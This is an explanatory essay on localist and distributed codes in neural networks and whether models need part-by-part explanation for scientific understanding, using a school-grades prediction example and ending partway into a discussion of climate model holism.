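# Localist and distributed representation in neural models, and whether science needs to explain a model by its parts

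## What localist, distributed and compositional mean

Localist and distributed representation are two ways a neural network can carry content. In a localist code, one part of the network stands for one thing, so a person who knows the code can read that part by itself. In a distributed code, the content lies in a pattern over many parts, and each part belongs to many patterns. Most trained networks use distributed codes, and scientists now rely on such networks for tasks as different as tracking particles at CERN and predicting protein structures. Their success has sharpened the question in the philosophy of science of whether a model can give scientific understanding of something if nobody can explain the model by its parts.

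An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar pieces called units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a single number, its activation. (A common rule keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.) Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer holds the data, the last holds the prediction, and the ones between are hidden layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with known answers and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error, without anyone specifying what each hidden unit should respond to.

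### Four animals, four units or two

Suppose a network has to tell four animals apart, using units that are either on (1) or off (0).

| Animal | Localist code: four units, one each | Distributed code: units A and B, shared |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1000 | 10 |
| Dog | 0100 | 01 |
| Duck | 0010 | 11 |
| Hen | 0001 | 00 |

The localist code gives each animal its own unit. In the distributed code, unit A is on for cats and ducks, unit B is on for dogs and ducks, and both are off for hens. Two units are enough for these four animals because they have four combinations of on and off. Ten units could represent 1,024 animals, while the localist code would need 1,024 units.

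Removing a unit affects the two networks differently. Without its third unit, the localist network has no code for ducks, but its codes for cats, dogs and hens are unchanged. Without unit B, the distributed network can no longer tell a duck from a cat or a dog from a hen, so the loss affects all four animals.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of the idea. A localist code uses one unit for each item. In a distributed code, each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together represent the item their sets have in common. For example, if unit A's set is cat and duck and unit B's is dog and duck, then A and B are both active for a duck. Only A is active for a cat, but A's set also includes duck, so identifying the cat requires knowing that B is off. With four units and two active at a time, the active units are enough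 to identify the item. There are six possible pairs, so the code can represent six animals, each of which is the only animal in both of its units' sets.

Larger distributed codes also have redundancy that the toy lacks, so losing a unit does less damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to turn the spellings of twenty three-letter words into their meanings. Thirty units coded the letters, thirty coded elements of meaning, and each of the twenty units in between took part in many words. The meanings were random, so a word's spelling gave no clue to what it meant. One unit per word seems most natural for this kind of task. After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one of the middle units typically caused slightly more errors on several words without losing any word altogether, so the damage did not reveal a particular word that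 the unit stood for. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

One argument for such codes is that they can reach a given precision with fewer units. To record the position of a dot on a square, a localist scheme divides the square into small separate zones with one unit each. A hundred units give a ten-by-ten grid, and doubling the precision takes four times as many units. For a feature with k dimensions, precision grows only with the kth root of the number of units. If the units instead cover large, overlapping circles, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. A straight path crosses more edges when the circles are more numerous or wider, so precision grows in proportion to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r the radius. For a feature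 with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies precision by 2⁵, or 32, even though each unit alone becomes less precise. Hinton and colleagues also explain that the gain has limits, because the pattern no longer separates the dots when many are on the square at once.

Shared units also help a network generalize. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, changing the weights to record that chimpanzees like onions will also shift the network's output for gorillas. If each species had a separate unit, a designer would have to add another process to get that effect.

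The advantage of a localist code is that people can read it. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, collects definitions in which a localist unit has a meaning on its own, while a distributed unit can't be interpreted without knowing the state of the others. Researchers still dispute which units are localist by this definition, partly because "no meaning on its own" can be a weak claim or a strong one. On the weak reading, a distributed unit can still have a content that anyone can write down, such as Unit A's "cat or duck", even though no ordinary word names it. The philosopher Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares this kind of distribution to a biological taxonomy, in which a family is the intersection of several broader ranks. On the strong reading, every weight in the network takes part in computing every content, and changing one weight alters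 what all the units contribute. It would then be impossible to list what any single unit represents, and only the entire function would carry content.

### Representation inside a network and representation of the world

So far "representation" has meant something inside a network. Duede calls this the functional conception, on which a pattern of activations counts as a representation because it has identifiable effects on behaviour or helps the system reach some goal. Neuroscientists and AI researchers mostly use the word this way. Philosophers of science more often use a relational conception, on which a whole model represents its target, the real-world phenomenon it is about. For example, a scale model of a bridge represents the bridge because its features resemble, correspond to or denote the bridge's features.

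Trained networks contain functional representations. Duede argues that they also represent relationally, at least in their input and output layers, because scientists take the numbers there to denote quantities such as a person's height in centimetres. He finds no good general reason to believe that the hidden units, layers and weights stand for individual aspects of the target. He therefore classes networks as highly idealized models and compares them to the lattice gas, a model that reproduces the large-scale flow of fluids even though time in it advances in discrete steps on a flat grid. The grid does not depict what fluids are made of. Duede's argument works best against people who assume that hidden units match parts of the world before they have examined the network. It is less clear how much it proves about a particular network on which someone has done careful experiments.

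People often confuse the distinction between localist and distributed representation with the one between elementwise and holistic representation. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call a model elementwise representational if every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the target, and holistic if only the model as a whole does. Their distinction is about how a model's elements relate to its target, whereas "localist" and "distributed" describe how a network's units relate to the items they code.

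Whether a network's code is localist is a separate question from whether each of its elements corresponds to something in what it models. In the localist animal network, one unit stands for ducks, but the weights leading into it need not correspond to anything about ducks. Conversely, in a simulation of a patch of brain tissue with one unit for each neuron and one weight for each synapse, every element would have a counterpart in the tissue, even if the code for any one remembered object ran across thousands of units. In practice, the two questions are linked. Freiesleben and colleagues point to distributed coding when they argue that attempts to read trained networks element by element will fail.

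Understanding a model is also different from using it to understand the world. Duede separates model-directed interpretation, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which concerns what the model reveals about its target. For example, image classifiers can pick up on the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. A researcher who finds that a classifier identifies eagles by the blur has learned about the classifier but not about eagles. Freiesleben and colleagues draw a similar distinction between auditing a model and doing science with it. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or standards, while a scientist trusts it enough to draw conclusions about something not yet known. They treat auditing as an indispensable first step, so understanding the model may well be necessary for understanding the world through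 it, but the eagle example shows that it is not sufficient.

### Three senses of "compositional"

In mathematics, composing functions means applying one to the output of another. A network with three layers of weights computes f(x) = g₃(g₂(g₁(x))), where g₁ is the operation of the first layer, and so on. Every layered network is compositional in this sense, regardless of what, if anything, its units represent.

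In the study of language and thought, a phrase is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton uses the example of a big, yellow Volkswagen. A strictly localist network would need a unit for that combination, and its designer would have to say whether the unit was set aside in advance or created when needed. A network with semantic composition would build the combination from its codes for "big", "yellow" and "Volkswagen".

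Function composition, in which each layer feeds into the next, does not establish semantic composition, in which simple concepts combine into complex ones. Duede examines a network from materials science that predicted the formation enthalpy of compounds, which is the heat taken up or given off when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers who built it looked at the activations and reported that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed what they needed to show, that the layers represent such contents at all. He adds that content can get lost between layers. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can lead a classifier to a confident and absurd answer,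 which would be strange if each layer reliably passed on the meaning of the one before. The grouping of the elements is still a real finding about the activations, but inspection alone could not settle whether the predictions depended on it.

In its remaining sense, "compositional" describes an explanation that accounts for what a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they are organized. In the life sciences, this usually means describing a mechanism. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and the organization of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most commonly cited definitions.

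Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the heart as an example. Its parts include four chambers, which contract and relax, and four valves, which stop blood from flowing backwards. The organization is partly spatial, since each valve has to sit between the right spaces, and partly a matter of timing. Together, these facts explain how the heart pumps blood. They contrast this with explanation by law. Biologists could state as a law that, under certain conditions, cells producing ATP, the compound in which they store energy, consume at most one molecule of oxygen for every three molecules of ATP. That would describe the phenomenon precisely but not explain why it occurs. Bechtel and Abrahamsen claim that much scientific explanation in the life sciences, and perhaps elsewhere, works through mechanisms, but not that all of it does.

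Compositional explanation requires parts whose contribution someone can state, but it does not require semantic composition. A heart valve, for example, has a function but no meaning. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) apply the definition of a mechanism to neural networks and describe mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow. In one respect, networks fit the definition easily, since units are parts, weighted sums are operations, and the layers supply the organization. But a list of several million weighted sums does not explain how a network recognizes an eagle, and with a distributed code it is unclear whether single units are the right parts to list.

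### Opacity and the complaint

Philosophers call a system opaque when its users lack this sort of knowledge. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, developed the idea for simulations. On his account, a process is opaque to a person who does not know everything that matters to why it gives its results. In a stronger version, which Duede applies to trained networks, a process is opaque when it is impossible for anyone to know all of this. A network can be opaque even if every weight is open to inspection.

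Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) divides transparency into three forms. One can know the algorithm a system follows, how the code realizes that algorithm, or how the code ran on particular hardware and data. A person may have one of these without the others. According to Duede, trained networks lack transparency of the algorithm, because nobody can identify the high-level rules that lead from input to output. They also lack transparency of its realization, because it is unclear whether or how the weights carry out such rules. Distributed coding makes the realization especially hard to trace because the rules, if they exist, may have no particular location in the network.

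Scientists want to explain phenomena as well as predict them, and to tell real findings from artifacts of the computation. To do either, they rely on knowing what a model's parts represent and do. The scientific complaint against models whose parts mean nothing alone is that their correct predictions don't help users understand why a phenomenon occurs.

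## Predicting school grades with a line and with a neural network

This complaint is easier to judge on a problem small enough to model with both a straight line and a neural network. Freiesleben and colleagues take one from education research, the relation between students' language and maths skills. Their data come from two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006, with 395 records in the maths dataset. The records include grades on a scale from 0 to 20 and details such as age, absences, study time and parents' education. The researchers use grades as a measure of skills and fit both models to the data. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than as serious social science.

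### What the numbers in the line mean

The line predicts a student's maths grade from the Portuguese grade alone:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade, which is 12.55. Each additional point in Portuguese raises the predicted maths grade by 0.77 (the slope), so the prediction for a student with 16 in Portuguese is about 13.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10.05 to 10.88 for the prediction at the average grade and from 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope. If researchers drew many new samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. Since the whole interval for the slope lies well above zero, Freiesleben and colleagues conclude with some confidence that language and maths skills are positively and strongly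 associated.

Subtracting 12.55 changes what the first number means but leaves every prediction the same. Without the subtraction, the first number would be 0.80, the expected maths grade of a student with zero in Portuguese. Very few students in the data scored below 8, so 0.80 describes almost nobody. The meaning of a part therefore depends on how the modeller has set up the rest. Elementwise representation allows this, because it requires only that each element has a fixed meaning once the rest of the model is in place.

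Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon is a fuller example of an elementwise model. Its variables stand for the two bodies, its equation stands for the attraction between them, and the masses and the gravitational constant set the strength of that attraction. Modellers build in this match by choosing a few variables, allowing only simple relations between them, and trying to interpret or remove any part that has no meaning. But full elementwise representation is an extreme case. The school model has a noise term for everything about maths grades that Portuguese grades don't explain, and this term doesn't stand for any particular thing about students. In an earlier version of the paper, Freiesleben and colleagues describe a continuum and give the wave function in physics as an example of an element that is hard to interpret.

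Elementwise models make surrogative inference easy, that is, drawing a conclusion about a target by reasoning about a model of it. Here, a researcher can do so by reading off the slope. But the conclusion is only as accurate as the line's fit to the students. A straight line has one slope, so it assigns 0.77 to weak and strong students alike. If weak students follow a different pattern, the slope is still easy to read but describes them wrongly.

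### What changes with the network

The network uses all the available features and has three layers of weights. With x for the list of inputs, W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the tables of weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for constants that each layer adds, it computes

prediction = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where ReLU is the usual rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Freiesleben and colleagues compare the models by their mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between predicted and actual grades on data held back from training. The square root of that error gives a rough idea of a typical miss in grade points.

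| Model | Predictors | Test error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Portuguese grade only | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Linear model with many predictors | Many features | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Three-layer network | All available features | 8.9 | 3.0 |

The error falls from 16.0 to 8.9 both because the network has more information than the line and because its form is more flexible. The middle row helps to separate these two changes. Extra predictors account for 3.6 of the 7.1 points even when the model stays linear, and the remaining 3.5 come with the switch to a network. The linear model with many predictors is still elementwise, since each coefficient describes what one feature adds after a linear adjustment for the others. In this example, the fair comparison between a model with readable parts and the network is therefore an error of 12.4 against 8.9, or a difference of about half a grade point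 in a typical miss. With so few students, a different split between training and test data could easily change these figures.

No weight in the network can be read the way the slope can. The first table alone has 961 weights, in 31 rows and 31 columns. When the Portuguese grade enters a hidden unit through a positive weight, a higher grade raises the unit's sum. If the sum is still below zero, the activation stays at zero and the higher grade has no effect through this unit. If the sum is above zero, the activation rises, but later weights may turn this into a higher or a lower prediction. The same weight can therefore raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights and on the student. In a linear model, however, a coefficient has the same effect on the prediction for every student once the modeller has chosen the features.

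The network still receives a Portuguese grade and returns a predicted maths grade, so only the parts in between have lost their individual meanings.

### Trying to restore meaning part by part

The hidden parts of a network may correspond to things in the world in ways that only careful study will reveal. People who expect this often assume that human concepts are close to the best ones for making predictions, and that training will therefore eventually rediscover them.

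Freiesleben and colleagues think single elements of a trained network are unlikely to match single things in the world. Ordinary training does nothing to enforce such a match, and some techniques work against it. Dropout, for instance, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. They also cite evidence, mostly from image classifiers, that units linked to a concept usually respond to other things too, and that changing such a unit often doesn't affect the prediction as expected. They conclude that studying single elements is a hopeless way to learn about the target.

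That conclusion seems somewhat stronger than the argument for it. Training could produce a readable unit without anyone enforcing it, so whether a particular network has one remains open until someone looks. The evidence they cite also bears more directly on single units than on combinations of units, which they discuss only briefly. Still, their positive proposal doesn't depend on settling this. Scientists already have accurate networks whose parts they can't read, and it would be useful to know what they can learn from those networks as they are.

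### What the whole network stands for

Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the network as a holistic representation instead of interpreting its parts. They trace the idea to Marschak's Maxim, a principle in economics that researchers can describe an aspect of the data directly, without first identifying its separate components in a model with meaningful parameters. To apply the principle to a network, they need to say what the whole network represents. They use statistical learning theory to answer this, and the answer depends on the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

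Suppose three students have identical records but get 8, 10 and 15 in maths. A model that receives only the records has to make the same prediction for all three. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 11, which gives a total loss of 26, compared with 29 for a prediction of 10. If the loss is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 10, which gives a total of 7, compared with 8 for the mean. In classification, if the loss counts wrong answers, the best prediction is the most probable category, while under cross-entropy it is the actual probability of every category.

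The school network used squared error, so an ideal version of it, called the optimal predictor, would return the average maths grade of all students who share a given description. The trained network only approximates this predictor. If the optimal predictor could answer a question about students, a network close to it should give roughly the right answer.

Someone still has to get that answer out of the network, and Freiesleben and colleagues call a tool for doing so a property descriptor. It takes the whole model and returns one property of the target, such as a curve or a number. In this way it does the job that the slope does in the linear model, without assuming that any weight has a meaning. The published paper sets out four steps for building one. (An earlier version had five, because it separated showing that a question has an answer from designing the descriptor that finds it.)

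The researcher starts by turning the scientific question "How do language skills relate to maths skills?" into a precise statistical one, "What is the expected maths grade for each Portuguese grade?" The expected grade is E[Y | P], the average maths grade Y among students with a given Portuguese grade P.

The next step is to check that the optimal predictor could supply this quantity, and with what extra information. The network's inputs include everything else in the record as well as the Portuguese grade. With R for these remaining features, the optimal predictor is m(P, R) = E[Y | P, R], which is more specific than the question requires. To get back to the Portuguese grade alone, the researcher averages over R:

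E[Y | P] = E[ E[Y | P, R] | P ] = E[ m(P, R) | P ]

The first equality is the rule of total expectation, which holds because a group's average equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by subgroup size. The second equality just substitutes m for the inner average. For example, suppose that among students with 12 in Portuguese, those who study a lot average 13 in maths and those who study little average 9. If the two groups are equally large, the overall average is 11. If only a quarter of the students study a lot, it is 10. The researcher therefore also needs to know how the other features are distributed among students with each Portuguese grade.

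The formula on the right is the property descriptor. Applying it at every Portuguese grade produces a curve that statisticians call a conditional partial dependence plot. The definition also requires a descriptor to be continuous, so that a small change in the model produces only a small change in the answer. Otherwise, a network very close to the optimal predictor could still give a badly wrong curve.

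The researcher doesn't have the optimal predictor or the true distribution of the other features, so the third step uses the trained network and a finite set of data instead. Freiesleben and colleagues add six copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. For each grade, they then average the network's predictions over all the real and altered records with that grade. They justify the shifts on the grounds that students' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. The resulting curve suggests that maths grades depend on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17.

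After this adjustment, the average at 12 includes students whose actual grades ranged from 9 to 15, together with their study habits and family backgrounds. That is reasonable if grades are as noisy as assumed, but if they are not, the curve averages together students who differ. The adjustment also gives the network an input at a grade of 3, where the data contain no students.

### Two sources of error

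The final step is to work out how far the curve may be from the truth. Model error arises because the network isn't the optimal predictor. It is the distance between the optimal predictor's curve and the network's curve, both computed from the true distribution of the other features. Estimation error arises because the researcher has only finite data. It is the distance between the network's curve computed from the true distribution and the one the researcher actually computes.

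If distance means squared difference, the expected model error has two components:

expected model error = bias² + variance

Variance measures how much the curve changes when the researcher trains the network on a different sample. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many samples. Estimation error has only variance, because the method requires an estimator that is correct on average. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate both variances by resampling the data many times, and find that most of the uncertainty in their curve comes from model error. Between 8 and 17, the confidence band is narrow enough for them to be very confident in the relation, but outside that range the true values may be far from the curve.

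The network's curve is flat at the extremes, where the line keeps rising, but there are too few students there to tell which is right.

Model error is harder to estimate. Resampling shows how much trained networks differ, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. The combined confidence band is valid only if the estimated curve is free of bias, and in the earlier version Freiesleben and colleagues call the corresponding assumption about the training algorithm strong and untestable. The later version points to statistical methods that can reduce bias. The test error doesn't show how close the network is to the optimal predictor either. Even that predictor would make some errors, since a student's record doesn't fully determine the maths grade, and nobody knows how much of the 8.9 is unavoidable.

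### When the detour through a network is worth it

A researcher who has both grades for every student may not need a network to answer this question. They could take everyone with 12 in Portuguese and average their maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a network when there is a more reliable way to compute the same thing. They see networks as mainly useful when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future. In those cases, a model can fill gaps between observations.

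Other questions about the same students are harder to answer with simple averages. One is whether the Portuguese grade carries any information about maths that isn't already in study time, absences, parents' education and the other features. A descriptor called conditional feature importance tests this. It replaces each student's Portuguese grade with another that is plausible given the student's other features, and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. If the other features already contained everything relevant, the error would not rise. In the school data, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the rise excludes zero, so a researcher may reject the idea that the Portuguese grade adds nothing. A coefficient in a multiple linear model addresses a similar question, but only for straight-line relations.

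Descriptors can score the same feature differently. One based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit in cooperative game theory, averages a feature's contribution over every set of other features. This term's Portuguese grade adds little if last term's is known and much more if it isn't. Averaging over both situations can give the grade a positive score even when its conditional importance is zero. Freiesleben and colleagues don't regard this as a contradiction, because the two descriptors measure different quantities. Two descriptors of the same quantity must agree given enough data.

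Many popular tools for explaining networks aren't designed to answer such a clear question. Attribution methods, for example, score how much each feature contributed to an output. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts the holistic account but reports a proof that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. The same research found that methods designed for a specific task could do much better, which fits the advice to choose a quantity of interest before choosing a tool. Oh still regards the explanations as approximations and says researchers need to test any conclusions drawn from them against further evidence.

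### The difference between auditing and learning about students

Freiesleben and colleagues think many disputes about these tools arise because people don't say whether they aim to check the model or to learn about its target. A calculation can suit one aim but not the other.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the school network treats girls and boys differently. She can change only the recorded sex and see whether the prediction changes. It doesn't matter if the altered record describes a student who is unlikely to exist, because the question is about the network's behaviour. She might also examine single weights, or try absurd combinations of inputs to find out where the network fails.

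A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among all the students. This can give an excellent Portuguese grade to a student whose other data make one very improbable. The network learned little or nothing about such cases in training, so its predictions for them may be of no use to a researcher studying real students. Descriptors used for scientific inference therefore have to account for how features occur together in the data.

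An audit can also compare a network's predictions with background knowledge. If teachers were sure that more absences never go with better maths results, a network that predicted otherwise would be suspect.

### Association only, and from similar students

Even a perfect descriptor applied to a perfect predictor would describe only associations. It could show that students with good Portuguese grades tend to have good maths grades, but not that extra Portuguese tuition would improve their maths, since parents' education might raise both grades. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student with a mediocre Portuguese grade and six absences. A search for similar records with a higher predicted maths grade suggests that three absences would be associated with a higher grade. This is a hypothesis that an experiment could test, but it doesn't show that attending three more classes would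 have raised this student's grade.

The line has the same limitation. Its slope has a clear meaning, but it also describes an association. So in this example, readable parts don't help answer causal questions. Researchers need further assumptions for that, such as that they have measured the features responsible for any misleading association between tuition and grades. With such assumptions, machine learning can help estimate the size of a causal effect. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (2023) distinguishes models built for causal inference from standard predictive models, which technical results rule out for causal inference. However, it proposes another way to get causal explanations from predictive models.

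The framework also assumes that the records are independent and come from the same distribution ("i.i.d."). Classmates share a teacher, so their grades may not be independent. Data from two schools in one region in 2005 and 2006 may also be a poor guide to grades at schools elsewhere, or at the same schools twenty years later. A confidence band computed from the original data would not reflect that risk.

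The method is also harder to apply to images and sound. It doesn't require meaningful hidden units, but it works far more easily when the inputs have meanings. Each input to the school network is something a researcher might ask about, such as absences or study time. An image classifier receives pixels, and hardly any scientific question is about the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would first have to translate a question about objects into one about pixels, and that such translations are notoriously hard to find.

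### Sullivan on networks as toy models

So far, "representation" has meant that a network approximates a statistical quantity. Some philosophers would require more than this before saying that the network represents students. On a similarity view, a model represents a target only if the two are sufficiently similar, and a network's arithmetic is very unlike what happens when a student learns maths.

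Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, replies that science already uses models that are nothing like their targets. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling put two kinds of pieces on a checkerboard and moved any piece that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even a modest preference for similar neighbours leads to a segregated board. In the model, unlike in a real city, moving costs nothing, there is no institutional racism, and each resident has only one preference. Yet many scientists think they learn something from the model.

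Sullivan explains this with an interpretive view of representation, which she takes from the philosopher James Nguyen. On this view, a model represents a target if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. For toy models, the key also weakens the claims. Segregation is inevitable on Schelling's board, but the translated claim is only that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. Similarly, a photograph with inverted colours looks less like the person in it than an ordinary photograph does, but a viewer who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it.

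She argues that networks are also highly idealized. A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, treats its inputs as causally independent. In the school data, that would ignore the likely influence of, say, parents' education on study time. The hidden layers can still combine the two to make a prediction, so the idealization concerns how the inputs came about. Engineers may also distort the data, and the network may learn reliable proxies instead of causes.

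Sullivan's case study is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions and reportedly identifies melanoma better than dermatologists. Its designers resized the images to 299 by 299 pixels and fed them in as arrays of colour values. Critics argued that the resulting loss of similarity undermines representation. Sullivan replies that the right key can undo this loss, as with the inverted photograph. To learn about melanoma, a researcher needs to translate twice. First, an interpretability method turns the weights into a statement about which visible features mattered. The researcher then turns it into a cautious claim about skin, such as that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma. Sullivan accepts that many of the model's internal parts may represent nothing, as long as higher-level facts about the model can be translated.

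The comparison supports the case against the similarity view, but Schelling's model is easier to interpret than the skin network. Anyone can state Schelling's rule and follow how it leads to segregation. For the skin network, an interpretability method has to supply the fact to be translated, and the method may be wrong. Sullivan accepts that the right key may be unknown for a particular network, and that explanation tools are themselves idealized models that can fail. Her argument therefore shows that representation doesn't require similarity, but not that anyone has the key for a given network.

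She also offers a fallback for people who reject the interpretive view. Networks, like many toy models, can provide "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how something could happen without establishing that it does happen that way. Going further requires evidence from outside the model, as she argued in earlier work on understanding. She therefore proposes asking whether a network's idealizations fail, instead of whether the network resembles its target, but she leaves a full account of such failure for later.

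The school example is in one way stronger than a how-possibly explanation, because between grades 8 and 17 the curve estimates an actual association, with a stated uncertainty. But the curve only describes the association. Reading ability might help with maths problems, or hard-working students might do well in everything, and the network is compatible with both explanations.

### Kieval's reply and the role of architecture

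Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, agrees that idealization and interpretation matter but denies that most networks function like toy models, because scientists use them differently. Users of Schelling's model interpret its pieces as residents and its squares as homes, and reason with that interpretation. A generic network is one with an off-the-shelf design and little theory about the target. Its users normally just run it and accept the result as a claim about the world. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, since the conclusion is just the model's output.

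Kieval tests the point against two families of theories. Substantive theories hold that scientists learn from models through a real relation between model and target, such as similarity or denotation. On these theories, generic networks do not represent their targets because their users have no shared practice of matching parts of the network to features of the target. Deflationary theories require no such relation, only that scientists can justify their inferences from the model.

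The deflationary theory of the philosophers Khalifa, Millson and Risjord still sets five conditions for justifying such an inference. Scientists must be able to derive the conclusion from the model, have sound measurements, show that the model is relevant to the question, and know of no facts that defeat the conclusion. They must also characterize the model, which means interpreting its elements in light of what they know about the target. Kieval thinks that users of generic networks can often manage derivation, measurement and relevance, but that characterization is missing.

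If representation requires characterization, many successful scientific tools don't represent anything. But if any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another counts as representation, the term covers so much that it risks becoming trivial.

Kieval's solution is to look at how engineers design networks. A theory about the target can limit what a network can learn, even when nobody can read what it did learn. The main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Kieval, its design requires the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. For any three amino acids A, B and C, the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Any real arrangement in space satisfies this, so the constraint excludes impossible structures. Kieval calls such design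 choices indirect characterization. They give scientists some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure in its target, though later evidence could overturn that reason.

The school network is a weak case by this standard, because its three dense layers would be equally suitable for predicting crop yields or house prices, and nothing in them reflects how students learn.

Still, property descriptors weaken the claim that users only calculate. Kieval's examples of interpretability methods, linear probes and activation patching, are ways to look for information inside a network. The objection to them is that they explain what the network does without giving a usable representation of the target. The Portuguese curve instead uses the network's behaviour over many records, and a statistical argument connects the result to a specific fact about students. A researcher who draws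 a conclusion from the curve has done more than accept one prediction after another. The loss and the data give the network as a whole an interpretation, but its inner parts still have none, so this isn't characterization in the full sense.

Kieval also describes the alternative somewhat inconsistently. In some places, networks represent only if their designs encode theory about the target. In others, a generic design merely gives weaker grounds for the same inference. The weaker claim seems easier to defend, because every design favours some functions over others, and it would be strange if a single constraint turned a predictor into a representation. An enormous range of wrong protein shapes would still satisfy the triangle inequality, so the network's accuracy has to come largely from data and training.

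Kieval's proposal helps most with the part of the school curve that the data can't support. Between grades 8 and 17, there are enough students to estimate the average and its uncertainty. Below 8, the curve depends on whatever pattern the network continues, and the argument from the optimal predictor does little to show whether that pattern is right. Freiesleben and colleagues make the compatible point that researchers should trust a network outside its data only if the learning algorithm includes a strong and suitable bias. Geometry provides such a bias for proteins. A designer working with school grades might require that the predicted maths grade never fall as the Portuguese grade rises, but the evidence for that rule would be much weaker than the evidence for the triangle inequality.

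## Climate models whose errors are hard to trace to one component

Climate models have much of what the school network lacked. Modellers write in the physics of moving air and water, and they give each large piece of the program a clear job, such as simulating the ocean, sea ice or clouds. Even so, these models have been criticized as too complicated to understand. The biologist Richard Levins made this complaint about "brute force" models in the 1960s, and *The strategy of model building in climate science* applies it to today's climate models. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued more specifically that when a global climate model goes wrong, it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to say which part is responsible. If so, giving every part a meaning is not enough to make a model explainable by its parts.

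### What modularity promises

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described the ideal in his 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly across subsystems. A building with thick walls between its rooms is an example. Over a few minutes, the temperature in one room depends almost entirely on what happens there. Over a day, heat leaks through the walls, but each room responds only to the average temperature next door, not to where the heater is in that room.

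Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, retells Simon's story of two watchmakers to show why engineers like modular systems. Each watch has 1,000 pieces. Tempus adds them one at a time, and whenever he answers the telephone, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora puts ten pieces into a module, ten modules into a larger module and ten of those into a watch, so when he takes a call he loses only the module he is working on. If the chance of a call is 1 per cent at each piece, Hora completes any given set of ten without interruption about 90 per cent of the time, while Tempus completes all 1,000 pieces about once in 23,000 attempts.

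The same structure makes repairs easier. If a watch runs slow, Hora can test one module by itself, replace it and expect the others to work as before. Standard guidelines for checking large simulations also rely on this structure, since engineers validate each module separately and then combine the modules in a controlled way.

### Why the parts of a climate model don't separate

A global climate model uses a grid to calculate how mass and energy move through the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Many important processes, such as cloud formation and turbulence, are too small for the grid to resolve. Modellers represent these with parameterizations, sub-models that estimate a process's overall effect from the conditions in each grid cell.

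Lenhard and Winsberg say that modellers have analytic understanding of a climate model when they can identify how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. They argue that modellers lack this understanding, partly because the sub-models exchange results throughout the simulation. For example, clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ground, the ground warms and releases moisture, and the moisture changes the clouds. The output is therefore the product of modules interacting, "not the interaction of the results of the modules". They call this fuzzy modularity. The program's modules don't divide the model's behaviour into pieces that anyone can study separately.

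This makes it hard to trace an error to one component. Suppose modellers replace both the cloud scheme and the scheme for aerosols, the small airborne particles on which cloud droplets form. They run all four combinations of old and new schemes and record the warming each predicts.

| | Old aerosols | New aerosols |
|---|---|---|
| Old clouds | 3.0°C | 3.1°C |
| New clouds | 3.2°C | 4.5°C |

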